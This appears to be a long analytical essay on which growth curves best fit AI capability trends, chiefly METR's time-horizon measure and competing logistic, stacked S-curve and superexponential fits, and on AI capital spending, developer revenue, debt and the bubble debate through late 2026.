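Here p is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t, and β sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. The constant h is the time horizon, the task length at which the exponent is zero and p is one half. The curve is logistic in task length rather than calendar time, so it doesn't build a ceiling into the trend.

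The same equation gives the horizon for any other success rate p, as h(1/p − 1)^(1/β). Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 has an h of about 12 hours and a β of about 0.6, so its horizon at an 80% success rate is only about 70 minutes.

A 12-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and models usually finish them much faster. It doesn't mean that the model can replace an employee for a day and a half, because METR's contractors start with little background knowledge, like a new hire, and need longer than someone who already knows the project.

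METR plots the logarithm of h against release date for the models that set a new record, and fits a straight line. The slope gives the doubling time.

### Seven months, four months, 3.6 months

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated that the time horizon of AI models had doubled every seven months since 2019, and possibly every four months in 2024. In early 2026 METR switched to a larger set of tasks, and its estimate for recent models fell to about four months. METR's update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports about 3.6 months. Doubling every seven months multiplies the time horizon by 3.3 in a year, and doubling every 3.6 months multiplies it by ten.

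Over shorter periods the pace has been uneven. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a horizon of 1 hour 32 minutes. Its GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released that November, reached 2 hours 42 minutes, a doubling time of 8.7 months. A forecaster at that point could reasonably have thought that progress was slowing. Then Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, more than four times as long, though some of that jump may come from METR's new tasks.

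When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, the best model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. We can test the two growth rates METR gave at the time by extending them a year from that model's results.

| Success rate | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 minutes | 2.7 hours | 6.7 hours | About 12 hours |
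| 80% | 15 minutes | 49 minutes | 2 hours | About 70 minutes |

At 50% success, the new model exceeded the faster forecast. At 80%, it fell between the two forecasts. An exponential was a reasonable choice of curve, but the long-run growth rate was too low.

Forecasters inside the field made the same mistake. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours. Seven weeks later, she withdrew that forecast because of Opus 4.6 and guessed more than 100 hours instead (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

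### A logistic with its inflection in June 2025

Ge, Bastani and Bastani made the most direct case for a plateau in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026). They fitted a logistic curve to METR's horizons for 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, plotted by release date. The curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper. METR had also fitted a logistic curve, but its inflection point was far in the future.

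A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at its inflection point, so the value there gives the ceiling. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's results for the models on either side of the inflection date as 1 hour 32 minutes for o3 in April and 1 hour 50 minutes for xAI's Grok 4 in July. The fitted curve must have been at roughly 1 hour 40 minutes at the inflection point in early June, so its ceiling was about 3 hours 20 minutes.

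AI models had already passed that ceiling. In December 2025, seven weeks before the paper's date, METR published an estimate of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. The later estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Even the low end of that interval is well above the ceiling.

The low ceiling resulted partly from how Ge and colleagues measured errors. They minimized the squared error in the horizon itself, while METR fits the logarithm. The choice matters a lot for a series that starts at 2 seconds, the figure for GPT-2 in *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026). If a curve puts GPT-2 at 200 seconds, a hundred times too high, the error is 3.3 minutes, the same as missing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max by 2%. On a logarithmic scale, the GPT-2 error is more than 200 times as large as the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max error.

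Squared error in hours or minutes therefore gives nearly all the weight to the last few models, which came from the slow period in 2025. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 3 hours 20 minutes that passes through the result for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would put GPT-4, from 2023, at about 10 seconds, whereas METR measured about 4 minutes.

Fitting the logarithms of METR's time horizons works better than fitting the raw values, because the errors are roughly proportional to the horizons and the claim of exponential growth covers the whole record. METR objects to the logistic because growth has shown no sign of slowing, so small changes in the data can produce very different fitted ceilings.

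### Two S-curves multiplied together

Ge and colleagues also proposed a version of stacked S-curves. They separated a model's base ability, which comes from training on large amounts of text and other data, from reasoning, the ability to work through a problem in steps before answering. OpenAI released the first model specifically trained for this, o1-preview, in September 2024. Their equation is

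h = γ₁ × b(t) × (1 + γ₂ × r(t))

where b and r are logistic curves for base ability and reasoning, and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. The reasoning term is zero for models that don't reason. Because the two abilities multiply, rapid progress in reasoning can keep the total rising after base ability has leveled off.

They supported the idea with a theorem about a simpler product of k logistic curves,

f(x) = σ(x − α) × σ(x − 2α) × … × σ(x − kα)

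where x is time, σ(x) means 1/(1 + exp(−x)), and the inflection points are α apart, with α at least 2. The theorem bounds f in three periods:

- Before time 0, f grows like exp(kx). Each curve is far below its ceiling and grows at a rate of 1, and growth rates add when curves multiply.
- Between time 0 and kα, f is roughly exp(−(α/2)(k − x/α)²).
- After kα, f stays between 1/4 and 1.

The proof replaces each curve that has passed its inflection point with a number close to 1, and each of the others with an exponential. It then shows that the resulting errors stay within fixed limits.

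In the middle period, which is meant to explain why progress has looked exponential, the logarithm of f has a slope of k − x/α. That slope falls steadily, whereas exponential growth would keep it constant. With three curves spaced 4 units apart, the growth rate is about 3 until time 4, 2 until time 8, 1 until time 12, and close to zero after that. On a logarithmic chart, the product of these curves bends downward throughout, whereas METR's record has bent upward.

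The equation fitted to AI can bend upward because of the 1 in its second bracket. While reasoning is negligible, the bracket stays near 1 and adds no growth. When reasoning improves, growth speeds up. The theorem leaves out that 1, so it doesn't cover the upward bend, the feature that matters most for the recent record.

Ge and colleagues compared five curves on the same 15 models. Three of the curves have two components each, which are both logistic, both exponential or both splines (flexible curves made of joined polynomials). The errors are evidently in squared minutes, so the last column gives their square roots.

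| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| Single logistic | 27.37 | 5 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, logistic | 203.69 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 339.93 | 18 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, splines | 511.80 | 23 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, exponential | 2,874.67 | 54 minutes |

Of the five curves, the researchers fitted only the single logistic by minimizing this error, which gave it a large advantage. METR's line was fitted to minimize error in logarithms, and the two-component curves to maximize the likelihood of the models' successes and failures on individual tasks.

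The last row shows how much this matters. An exponential with two components is nearly identical to a plain exponential when γ₂ is tiny, so on a fair test it should never fit much worse. Here its error is more than eight times that of the plain exponential. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair. They also tested every curve on the data used to fit it. They say they wanted to show that exponential forecasts are fragile, not to offer a rigorous forecast of their own.

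Their two-component curve has kept fitting new data for longer than the single logistic did. It puts the inflection point at 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. It stays close to METR's line until about July 2026, then levels off.

The curve can be tested because it limits future growth. A logistic can at most double after its inflection point, and base ability had already passed its own, so under this curve the horizon must grow less than fourfold after 6 June 2026. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, it would exceed that limit by mid-January 2027. Growth was still rapid in the November update, which is evidence against the curve but does not yet rule it out.

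### Four trends with the same past

Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, avoided some of these problems by fitting everything at once. Moss gave each AI model an ability and each task a difficulty, and estimated both from the models' successes and failures, as exam designers do with students and questions. In this analysis, difficulty rises with the logarithm of the time a person needs for the task, but two tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty.

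Moss then tried four shapes for the growth of ability over time: a straight line, a quadratic, a power law, and an S-curve with a ceiling on ability. Since ability corresponds to the logarithm of the horizon, a straight line means the horizon grows exponentially, and a quadratic means it grows superexponentially. A power law can curve upward or downward.

All four trends fit about equally well. Their scores for predicting left-out data differed by at most about 6 points when Moss used METR's newer task set, and by at most about 3 points with all the data since 2019. But their forecasts differed widely. The table gives the average date at which each trend reaches a 50% horizon of one month or 125 years, with 95% intervals in brackets.

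| Trend in ability | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

The linear trend gave a doubling time of 4.3 months, with an interval from 3.7 to 5.1. The power law bent upward, so it did not support growth slower than exponential. Moss also tried a curve that becomes infinite on a particular date, but after fitting, the estimated date was still close to the one assumed at the start.

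A METR researcher replied that including the early models would probably make the linear trend or a slightly upward-bending power law fit better. Moss added those models and found much the same result, except for a visible kink that no single smooth trend fit well.

S-curves usually fit early data well, so the saturating curve's good score doesn't mean a plateau is as likely as continued growth. The equal scores show only that the record up to early 2026 was too short to distinguish these shapes.

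### The arrival of reasoning models

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, asked what caused that kink. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested eight curves on four measures of capability:

- its own index, which combines many AI tests
- the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon
- an index built from mathematics tests
- an index built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems

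Of the eight curves, one was a straight line, one was a line with at most one bend, and one used two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The other five curved upward, with the fastest approaching infinity at a finite date.

Epoch fitted each curve to the early data, scored its predictions for later models, added one more observation, and repeated. The main score was the error on models released within six months of the last one used in the fit. This tests each curve on data left out of the fit, so it is stronger evidence than the comparison by Ge and colleagues.

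Separate lines for reasoning models and other models fit best on three of the four measures. Reasoning models brought a one-time jump in capability and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several of the upward curves fit nearly as well, so Epoch could not determine a precise growth rate.

WeirdML showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts at a problem and no outside tools, and companies probably haven't trained their models for these conditions. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which makes a change in slope hard to detect.

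None of the eight curves levels off, so the test can't provide evidence against a ceiling. Two of them could have shown a slowdown, because the bent line can bend downward and the line for reasoning models could have been the flatter one. On three measures, though, the data showed growth speeding up.

The best-fitting curve is also hard to use for forecasting. Nobody fitting trends in early 2024 could have drawn a line for reasoning models, because none existed. A forecaster who extends that line today assumes that no comparable speedup or slowdown is coming. Epoch's result fits the stacked S-curve account quite well, since a new method took over and raised the slope, but the second curve hasn't yet leveled off.

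There is a plausible reason to expect a slowdown. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, horizons were then growing about tenfold a year because companies were rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and learns from its successes. Spending on reinforcement learning started from a small base and could not keep growing as fast once it made up a sizable share of all computing costs, so the post predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. METR's November figure shows no slowdown so far.

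### AI that speeds up AI research

The argument for superexponential growth is that if better AI speeds up AI research, each doubling of the horizon should take less time than the last. Suppose the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Ten doublings would then take about 23 months, compared with 36 months if growth were exponential. Like Stine's curve for the speed of transport, this curve reaches infinity in a finite time, in this case 36 months.

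The most important evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR examined confidential material at Anthropic and estimated that the company was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up.

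Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The AI Futures Project, which published the forecasting scenario AI 2027, treats the report as a reason to expect an explosion of progress soon. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their forecasting model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%.

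They now expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027. Simple extrapolations mostly gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of their main model that matched a 1.7-fold speed-up, the median date was February 2027. Also requiring a speed-up of only 1.2-fold in May 2026 made the forecast later, because the model's typical run had been growing faster than that.

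That figure for May also weakens one argument for the feedback theory, which is that METR's doubling time has roughly halved, from seven months to 3.6, and this looks like an effect of feedback. Epoch dates the main acceleration to 2024, long before AI was doing much research. If AI was adding only about 20% to the pace of progress in May 2026, most of the speedup must have come from something else, probably the new training methods.

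An early superexponential forecast also did badly, and was too high by a factor of nearly six less than a year after publication. According to a comment in the discussion that tdo started, a superexponential line in AI 2027 put the 80% horizon at 4 hours by the end of 2025. METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.5, apparently the leading model at that point, was 42 minutes, almost exactly what a seven-month doubling time would have given.

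The Anthropic data may contain a jump as well as a steeper slope. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart of the company's models and found that it matched a large one-time gain from the Mythos models followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. A jump makes the slope look steeper than it is, and it may not happen again. METR had argued against a jump alone, and in dprkay's reading the slope also rose.

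Feedback at one company is still evidence of a mechanism, and most of the curves in this field lack such evidence. The superexponential forecast also requires the speed-up to keep growing. If AI doubles the pace of research only once, the result is a steeper straight line on a logarithmic chart.

### Work inside AI companies

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues that well-known charts of AI capability greatly overstate what AI can do in practice. He uses new data from OpenAI and Google on how well AI handles their own employees' work. Extrapolating METR's chart gives the best models an 80% horizon (the length of task, in human working time, that they complete with 80% success) of 26.7 hours on 1 September 2026. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for real work, about 12 minutes, and 177 times Google's, about 9 minutes.

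Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than either METR's trend or AI 2027 implied. This slower growth matters more for the choice of curve than the size of the gap does. If real work always lagged METR's tasks by a factor of 133, both would grow at the same rate, with real work about two years behind at the current pace. A gap that keeps widening means real work is growing on a slower exponential, or possibly not exponentially at all.

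Part of the gap comes from the extrapolation. Naam derived the 26.7-hour figure from Epoch's index because METR had not measured the newest models on its own scale. Starting from Opus 4.6's 70 minutes in February and doubling every 3.6 months gives only about 4.5 hours by September. That is still more than 20 times OpenAI's figure, so the basic point still holds.

Critics have also suggested that some of the companies' tasks were impossible, an objection that Naam discusses. Even a small share of impossible tasks would have a large effect. Suppose 15% of tasks at every length are impossible. A model would then have to succeed on 94% of the possible tasks to reach 80% overall. For a model like Opus 4.6, that would cut the 80% horizon from about 70 minutes to about 7.

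But a fixed share of impossible tasks would lower the whole line without changing its slope, so it can't explain slower growth. A change in the tasks people assign might explain it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that OpenAI's researchers gave their AI agents longer and more complex tasks during 2026. If tasks of the same length also got harder, the measured horizon would rise more slowly than the models improved. Success rates generally rose within several categories of difficulty.

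Four months of data from one company can't establish a growth rate, especially when METR's series slowed for longer than that in 2025 and then more than quadrupled. Still, METR's researchers agree with Naam about the direction. They found that models do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it.

The November update added tasks that call for judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, so the fast trend may partly reflect progress on tasks of that kind.

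### A scale that runs out of tasks

A time horizon has no upper limit, but the tasks used to measure it only go up to a certain length. By March 2026, Cotra considered even METR's enlarged task set nearly saturated. None of its roughly 230 tasks would take a person more than 30 hours. The set included 19 software tasks estimated to take more than 8 hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time.

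When a model succeeds at nearly all the tasks, its measured horizon becomes uncertain rather than levelling off as a test score would, because few failures remain to show where the model's limit is. The interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, which is 3.6 doublings, or more than a year of progress. In May 2026 METR warned that results above 16 hours were unreliable.

Near this limit, reasonable choices of method also start to matter. Barry recalculated the horizon of Opus 4.6 in several ways.

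| Method | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Standard | 12.0 hours |
| Counting every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours |
| Adjusting for errors in task lengths | 7.6 hours |
| Leaving out publicly available tasks | 7.2 hours |
| Both of the last two | 5.3 hours |

In the second row, improving a model's record unexpectedly shortens its horizon. This happens because a few careless failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve fall slowly, which stretches it further to the right. The adjustment for errors in task lengths is very uncertain, and Barry could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. Every figure in the table is still above the logistic ceiling of about 3 hours 20 minutes.

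The growth rate is more reliable than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in human completion times and for failed human attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. If every task takes humans twice as long as METR thinks, every horizon doubles but the doubling time stays the same.

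METR may have used stronger contractors for harder tasks, which would make those tasks look too short compared with the easy ones. This possible error is untested and could change the slope.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined whether the time a task takes humans is a consistent measure of its difficulty for AI. Using data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models, they estimated how difficulty rises with human time, without fixing the shape of the curve in advance. Difficulty rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of time, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose at all. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

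A flat stretch like this can make steady progress look like a sudden acceleration, and a steep one can make it look like a plateau. This doesn't seem to have seriously distorted the record so far. Nguyen and Fithian estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it to human time, and their results matched METR's published trend almost perfectly (r² = 0.996). They don't dispute the exponential growth, but warn that nobody knows whether tasks longer than a day will follow the same trend.

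Cotra points out that very long projects usually break down into shorter ones. If a model could reliably do 80-hour tasks, and a group of such models could divide up any larger project, the measured horizon might grow toward infinity after a modest gain in ability. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because someone still has to understand the whole project well enough to divide it. But because of this possibility, even if the horizon really did grow superexponentially, that would not prove that AI was improving ever faster.

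Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has units of equal size, so claims that AI is "improving exponentially" or "hitting the wall" have no firm meaning. That is right about capability in general, but a forecaster can avoid the problem by predicting a particular series, as people did with transistor counts, and then asking separately how much that series matters.

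### The best-supported curve

For software tasks that a computer can check, METR's record supports an exponential curve whose growth rate increased once, around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. The time horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, or 14 doublings in seven years. A logistic curve with a ceiling near the 2025 level does not fit this record. A curve whose growth rate keeps rising remains possible, but a single increase explains the same acceleration, and the doubling time has changed little since then. Moss estimated it at 4.3 months, and METR's updated estimate, based on different tasks, is 3.6 months.

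The record provides much less evidence about a higher ceiling. A logistic at a fifth of its ceiling grows only 20% more slowly than at the start, so its doubling time might have lengthened from about 2.9 months to 3.6. Uneven releases and changing tasks could easily hide that change. Yet such a curve would reach its inflection point in under six months, and its growth rate would keep falling afterward.

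An exponential is therefore a sensible default for about a year ahead. Beyond two or three years, the forecast depends mostly on the choice of curve, as Moss's dates show. Alexander's rule uses only the trend's age, which can't narrow the range much by itself. Continued growth also depends on how long companies can keep raising their spending on computing.

For work that needs judgment or can't be checked automatically, the evidence doesn't yet support any family of curves. The data from OpenAI and Google cover only months. If Naam is right that the gap is widening, the METR trend will keep overstating how soon AI can do real work of a given length, even if the trend continues.

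## AI investment, revenue and use: which curve fits

AI developers can keep training and running better models only while someone pays for the computing power. Spending on computing power is still growing exponentially. Revenue growth at the two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, sped up in early 2026 and has since slowed. The figures in the table come from Epoch AI, except those for ChatGPT, which OpenAI announced.

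| Series | Growth | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Capital spending by the five largest buyers | 1.7-fold a year since 2023 | Steady |
| New AI computing capacity | 2.5-fold a year since 2024 | Down from sixfold in 2023, then roughly steady |
| Computing used to train the largest models | Fivefold a year since 2020 | Steady |
| Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | 3.1-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, a rate of 7.5-fold a year in early 2026 | Rising until August 2026, falling since |
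| Weekly users of ChatGPT | Threefold a year from late 2023 to late 2025 | Falling since |

### Spending and computing power

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle put nearly $500 billion into data centers, chips and other equipment in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release*. If their spending kept growing as it had since 2023, it would reach $770 billion in 2026, more than the companies and analysts expected at the time. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the five companies spent $156.1 billion in the first quarter, almost exactly the $155.1 billion Epoch had projected.

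The companies then raised their plans. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the planned spending of all of them except Oracle at at least $640 billion in January and $720–740 billion by October. Adding the $50 billion that *AI Capex 2026* (Futurum, 2026) gives for Oracle brings the October total to $770–790 billion. For this one year, an exponential curve predicted spending better than the companies' own plans did.

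The four companies' spending plans give one hint of a slowdown. The companies had spent over $515 billion by the end of September, which leaves $205–225 billion for the last quarter. That would be between 2% less and 7% more than in the third quarter, when spending grew 22%. But the slowdown may not be real, because Fitzgerald counts Amazon's leases as spending, while Amazon's plan covers only cash. Fitzgerald expects the four to spend about $1 trillion in 2027.

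The two computing series in the table can't both continue for long. Suppose a developer uses 10% of the world's AI computing power, and its use grows fourfold a year while the total grows 2.5-fold. Its share would rise to 16% after one year and 41% after three, and would pass 100% in the fifth. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic's spending on computing is growing about fourfold a year, so this limit isn't far off. The largest developers could keep up that pace only if construction sped up, which Epoch AI thinks would take dramatic economic changes.

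### Revenue and users

*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the two developers' combined annualized revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) at $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August. It offers two possible explanations for the acceleration. AI may be avoiding the usual slowdown because it can automate more and more of the economy. Or the acceleration may be a temporary jump that came from AI coding agents becoming good enough for widespread use in late 2025.

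ChatGPT's launch had that kind of temporary effect. OpenAI's annualized revenue grew more than tenfold in 2023, to $1 billion, but only threefold in 2024. If coding agents are a second case, revenue is following stacked S-curves, and further growth depends on AI passing more thresholds of this kind.

The slowdown since August fits the second explanation better, though it has lasted only a few months. In the third quarter Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% and OpenAI's by about 50%, rates that would still multiply revenue nearly fivefold in a year. Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* that OpenAI's growth then stalled, with annualized revenue of $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and 20% below the company's target. Insiders mostly blamed the poor reception of its newest model, GPT-6.2. If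 they are right, OpenAI may be losing customers to competitors in a market that is still growing.

The number of users has a firmer limit. OpenAI reported 100 million weekly ChatGPT users in November 2023, 800 million in October 2025 and 900 million in February 2026. At 900 million, about one in nine people worldwide used it, so the number could double only about three more times. Paying users are a smaller group with more room to grow. OpenAI announced 50 million in February. According to 虎嗅's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, the number passed 100 million in December.

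Use is spreading much faster in some professions. Epoch AI found that 25% of new mathematics preprints acknowledged using AI in August 2026, up from 4% in April. The odds of an acknowledgment therefore rose eightfold in four months, although some mathematicians may only have become more willing to admit using AI.

### Three quarters of Anthropic's revenue

Anthropic's revenue was $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, up about 144% from the previous quarter, and $17 billion in the third, up about 47%. These figures come from the company's November filing, as reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). First-quarter revenue was therefore about $4.75 billion, which is consistent with the first-half total of $16.3 billion in *Anthropic posts nearly $17bn in third-quarter revenue* (Kitson, 2026).

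A logistic and a Gompertz curve each have three constants, so each can pass exactly through these three points. On a logistic, the gap between 1/y and 1/K shrinks by the same factor every quarter. In billions of dollars a quarter, the ceiling K therefore satisfies

(1/11.6 − 1/K)² = (1/4.75 − 1/K)(1/17 − 1/K)

which gives K = 19.6.

On a Gompertz curve, the change in ln y shrinks by the same factor each year or quarter. The changes here were 0.892 and then 0.382, so the factor is 0.428. The remaining changes add up to 0.382 × 0.428/(1 − 0.428), or 0.286, so the ceiling is 17 × exp(0.286), or 22.6.

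An exponential has only two constants and can't pass through all three points. It can either continue at the latest rate of 47% a quarter or follow the best fit to the logarithms of all three figures, which grows 89% a quarter. The table extends each curve a year in both directions.

| Curve | Third quarter of 2025, $ billion | Third quarter of 2027, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.3 | 19.6 |
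| Gompertz | 0.005 | 22.4 |
| Exponential, latest rate | 3.6 | 79 |
| Exponential, fitted to all three | 1.4 | 237 |

The highest forecast is twelve times the lowest. Neither S-curve can describe the whole period, because neither matches Anthropic's actual revenue of $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025. The Gompertz curve gives about $5 million for that quarter. The exponential fitted to all three points matches 2025 almost exactly, but its forecast for 2027 is a yearly rate of nearly $950 billion, which is hard to believe.

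With the 2025 figure included, revenue grew by an average of 84% a quarter, then by 144%, then by 47%. The growth rate of a single logistic or Gompertz curve never rises, so this pattern looks more like a burst on top of some slower growth. The burst hides the slower rate, which is the one a forecaster needs.

Small changes in the revenue data also move the ceilings. Anthropic says price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Adding that back raises the Gompertz ceiling from $22.6 billion to $25.4 billion. One apparent slowdown has also already proved wrong. Epoch AI noted early in 2026 that Anthropic's growth might have slowed from tenfold to sevenfold a year, but the company's annualized revenue then more than tripled in a single quarter.

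### Commitments and debt

Large commitments to pay for capacity years ahead are a warning sign of overshoot. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, which is 13 times its current yearly revenue. That total excludes another estimated $150–175 billion in computing payments (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue*, 2026).

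Whether that is reckless depends on which curve revenue follows. The $895 billion equals more than eleven years of revenue if revenue levels off at the logistic ceiling, but less than three years if revenue first grows by 47% a quarter for one more year. The payments are spread over many years, and Anthropic expects long-term capacity to cost less than the short-term computing it now buys, but it would still owe the money if its customers left.

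The largest buyers have mostly paid for their expansion out of income, but that is becoming difficult. Epoch AI found that the five companies' cash from operations was growing 23% a year and their capital spending 70%. At those rates, spending would exceed cash from operations around the third quarter of 2026. Fitzgerald's figures put four of the companies near that point. Their free cash flow (cash from operations minus capital spending) fell to $62 billion over the latest twelve months, from $209 billion a year earlier.

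Amazon, Google and Meta all had negative free cash flow in the third quarter. Epoch's trends had suggested this would not happen until early 2027 for Google and the third quarter of 2027 for Meta. However, a fine and a large inventory bill made Google's quarter look worse. All five companies were still profitable when Epoch did its analysis, partly because accountants spread the cost of equipment over its working life.

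AI developers depend more on outside money. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's expansion. About $35 billion pays for Google's AI chips and the rest for building data centers. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, guarantees most of the chip debt, and Google backs some of the rent that repays the data center debt. Lenders accepted 5.75% on most of the guaranteed chip debt but required 8.5% on the unguaranteed portion, which is repaid last.

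Epoch concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth. That seems right for the middle of 2026, but the guarantees could fail if demand for AI fell, because Broadcom would lose chip sales just when Anthropic's lenders called on it to pay. OpenAI is already finding investors harder to persuade. It expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, and Huxiu reports that it cut the target for its latest funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion and had raised only about $11 billion by early November.

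### Busy data centers

There is very little sign of idle capacity. In February, Microsoft had $80 billion of cloud orders that it couldn't fill for lack of electricity, according to Futurum. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) found in April that record spending still wasn't providing enough computing to meet demand. TMTPost's *谷歌暴跌、亚马逊失血、微软发债* (2026) reports that by October the big cloud companies had orders stretching into 2028.

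Much of this evidence comes from companies that sell computing and have reason to describe it as scarce, so prices are better evidence. Anthropic says in its filing that short-term computing "currently costs significantly more" than computing under its long contracts. In a glut, owners of idle machines would discount short-term deals. American telecom companies in 2001 had fiber that carried no traffic, and AI companies have nothing comparable.

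Full data centers don't rule out overshoot, though, because scarcity leads builders to order too much. Better software also adds capacity without new construction. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the computing power behind it grew only 2.6-fold. Better equipment similarly multiplied the capacity of telecom fiber, on a larger scale.

Demand is also concentrated. OpenAI and Anthropic earn 89% of the revenue of 34 leading AI start-ups, according to The Decoder, so trouble at either one would quickly affect its suppliers.

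### The fall in AI shares

Investors reacted to OpenAI's stalled growth as if it threatened the whole industry. On 4 December, Nvidia fell 7.8% and the Nasdaq Composite index fell 2.4%, losing nearly all of its gains from the week before, according to Global Times's *“钱”途未卜？OpenAI增长卡壳引恐慌* (2026). The article also blames a hostile Senate hearing that Nvidia's chief executive faced. Shares in the chip makers Micron, Broadcom and Intel fell too, along with those of many energy companies and contractors that help build data centers.

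Only weeks earlier, in November, Anthropic had raised a record $81 billion when it first sold shares to the public, according to Landymore. The sale brings AI closer to meeting one of Goldfarb and Kirsch's conditions for a bubble, the existence of specialized companies with publicly traded shares. Until then, most of the money had gone into large companies with other businesses.

Falling share prices are a poor guide to when spending will fall. Spending on British railways kept rising for two years after railway share prices peaked. With a similar delay, AI capital spending could set records throughout 2027 and collapse soon afterward.

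### The debate over a bubble

In 2026, analysts drew different conclusions from the same results. S&P Global (2026) describes an investment cycle of "stretch", "overshoot" and "digest", which turns when the next investment no longer returns more than it costs to finance. It also reports analysts' forecasts that five companies will account for 52% of capital spending in the S&P 500 by 2028, up from 13% in 2020. Spending cuts by only a few companies would then affect the whole economy.

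Hebe Chen, an analyst at the brokerage Vantage, told reporters after OpenAI's stall that investors had another concrete reason to doubt the boom would last. But Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, expects the company's cloud business to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. Jassy has an obvious interest in forecasting growth, but he also sees customers' orders.

S&P Global's *Hyperscaler earnings quarterly* (2026) shows why both positions are reasonable. It reported in March that demand exceeded supply, but that analysts could not yet trace appreciable returns to the investment. A company can sell everything it builds and still lose money if it paid too much to build it, and many railway shareholders lost money this way.

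### The size of the build-out

AI capital spending is close to $1 trillion a year worldwide, equal to about 3% of American GDP, according to clawdbytes (2026), an automated summary of Epoch's work. American telecom spending peaked at about 1.2% of GDP, and British railway spending at 7.3%. The AI figure is a little too high for this comparison because companies are building some of the data centers outside the United States.

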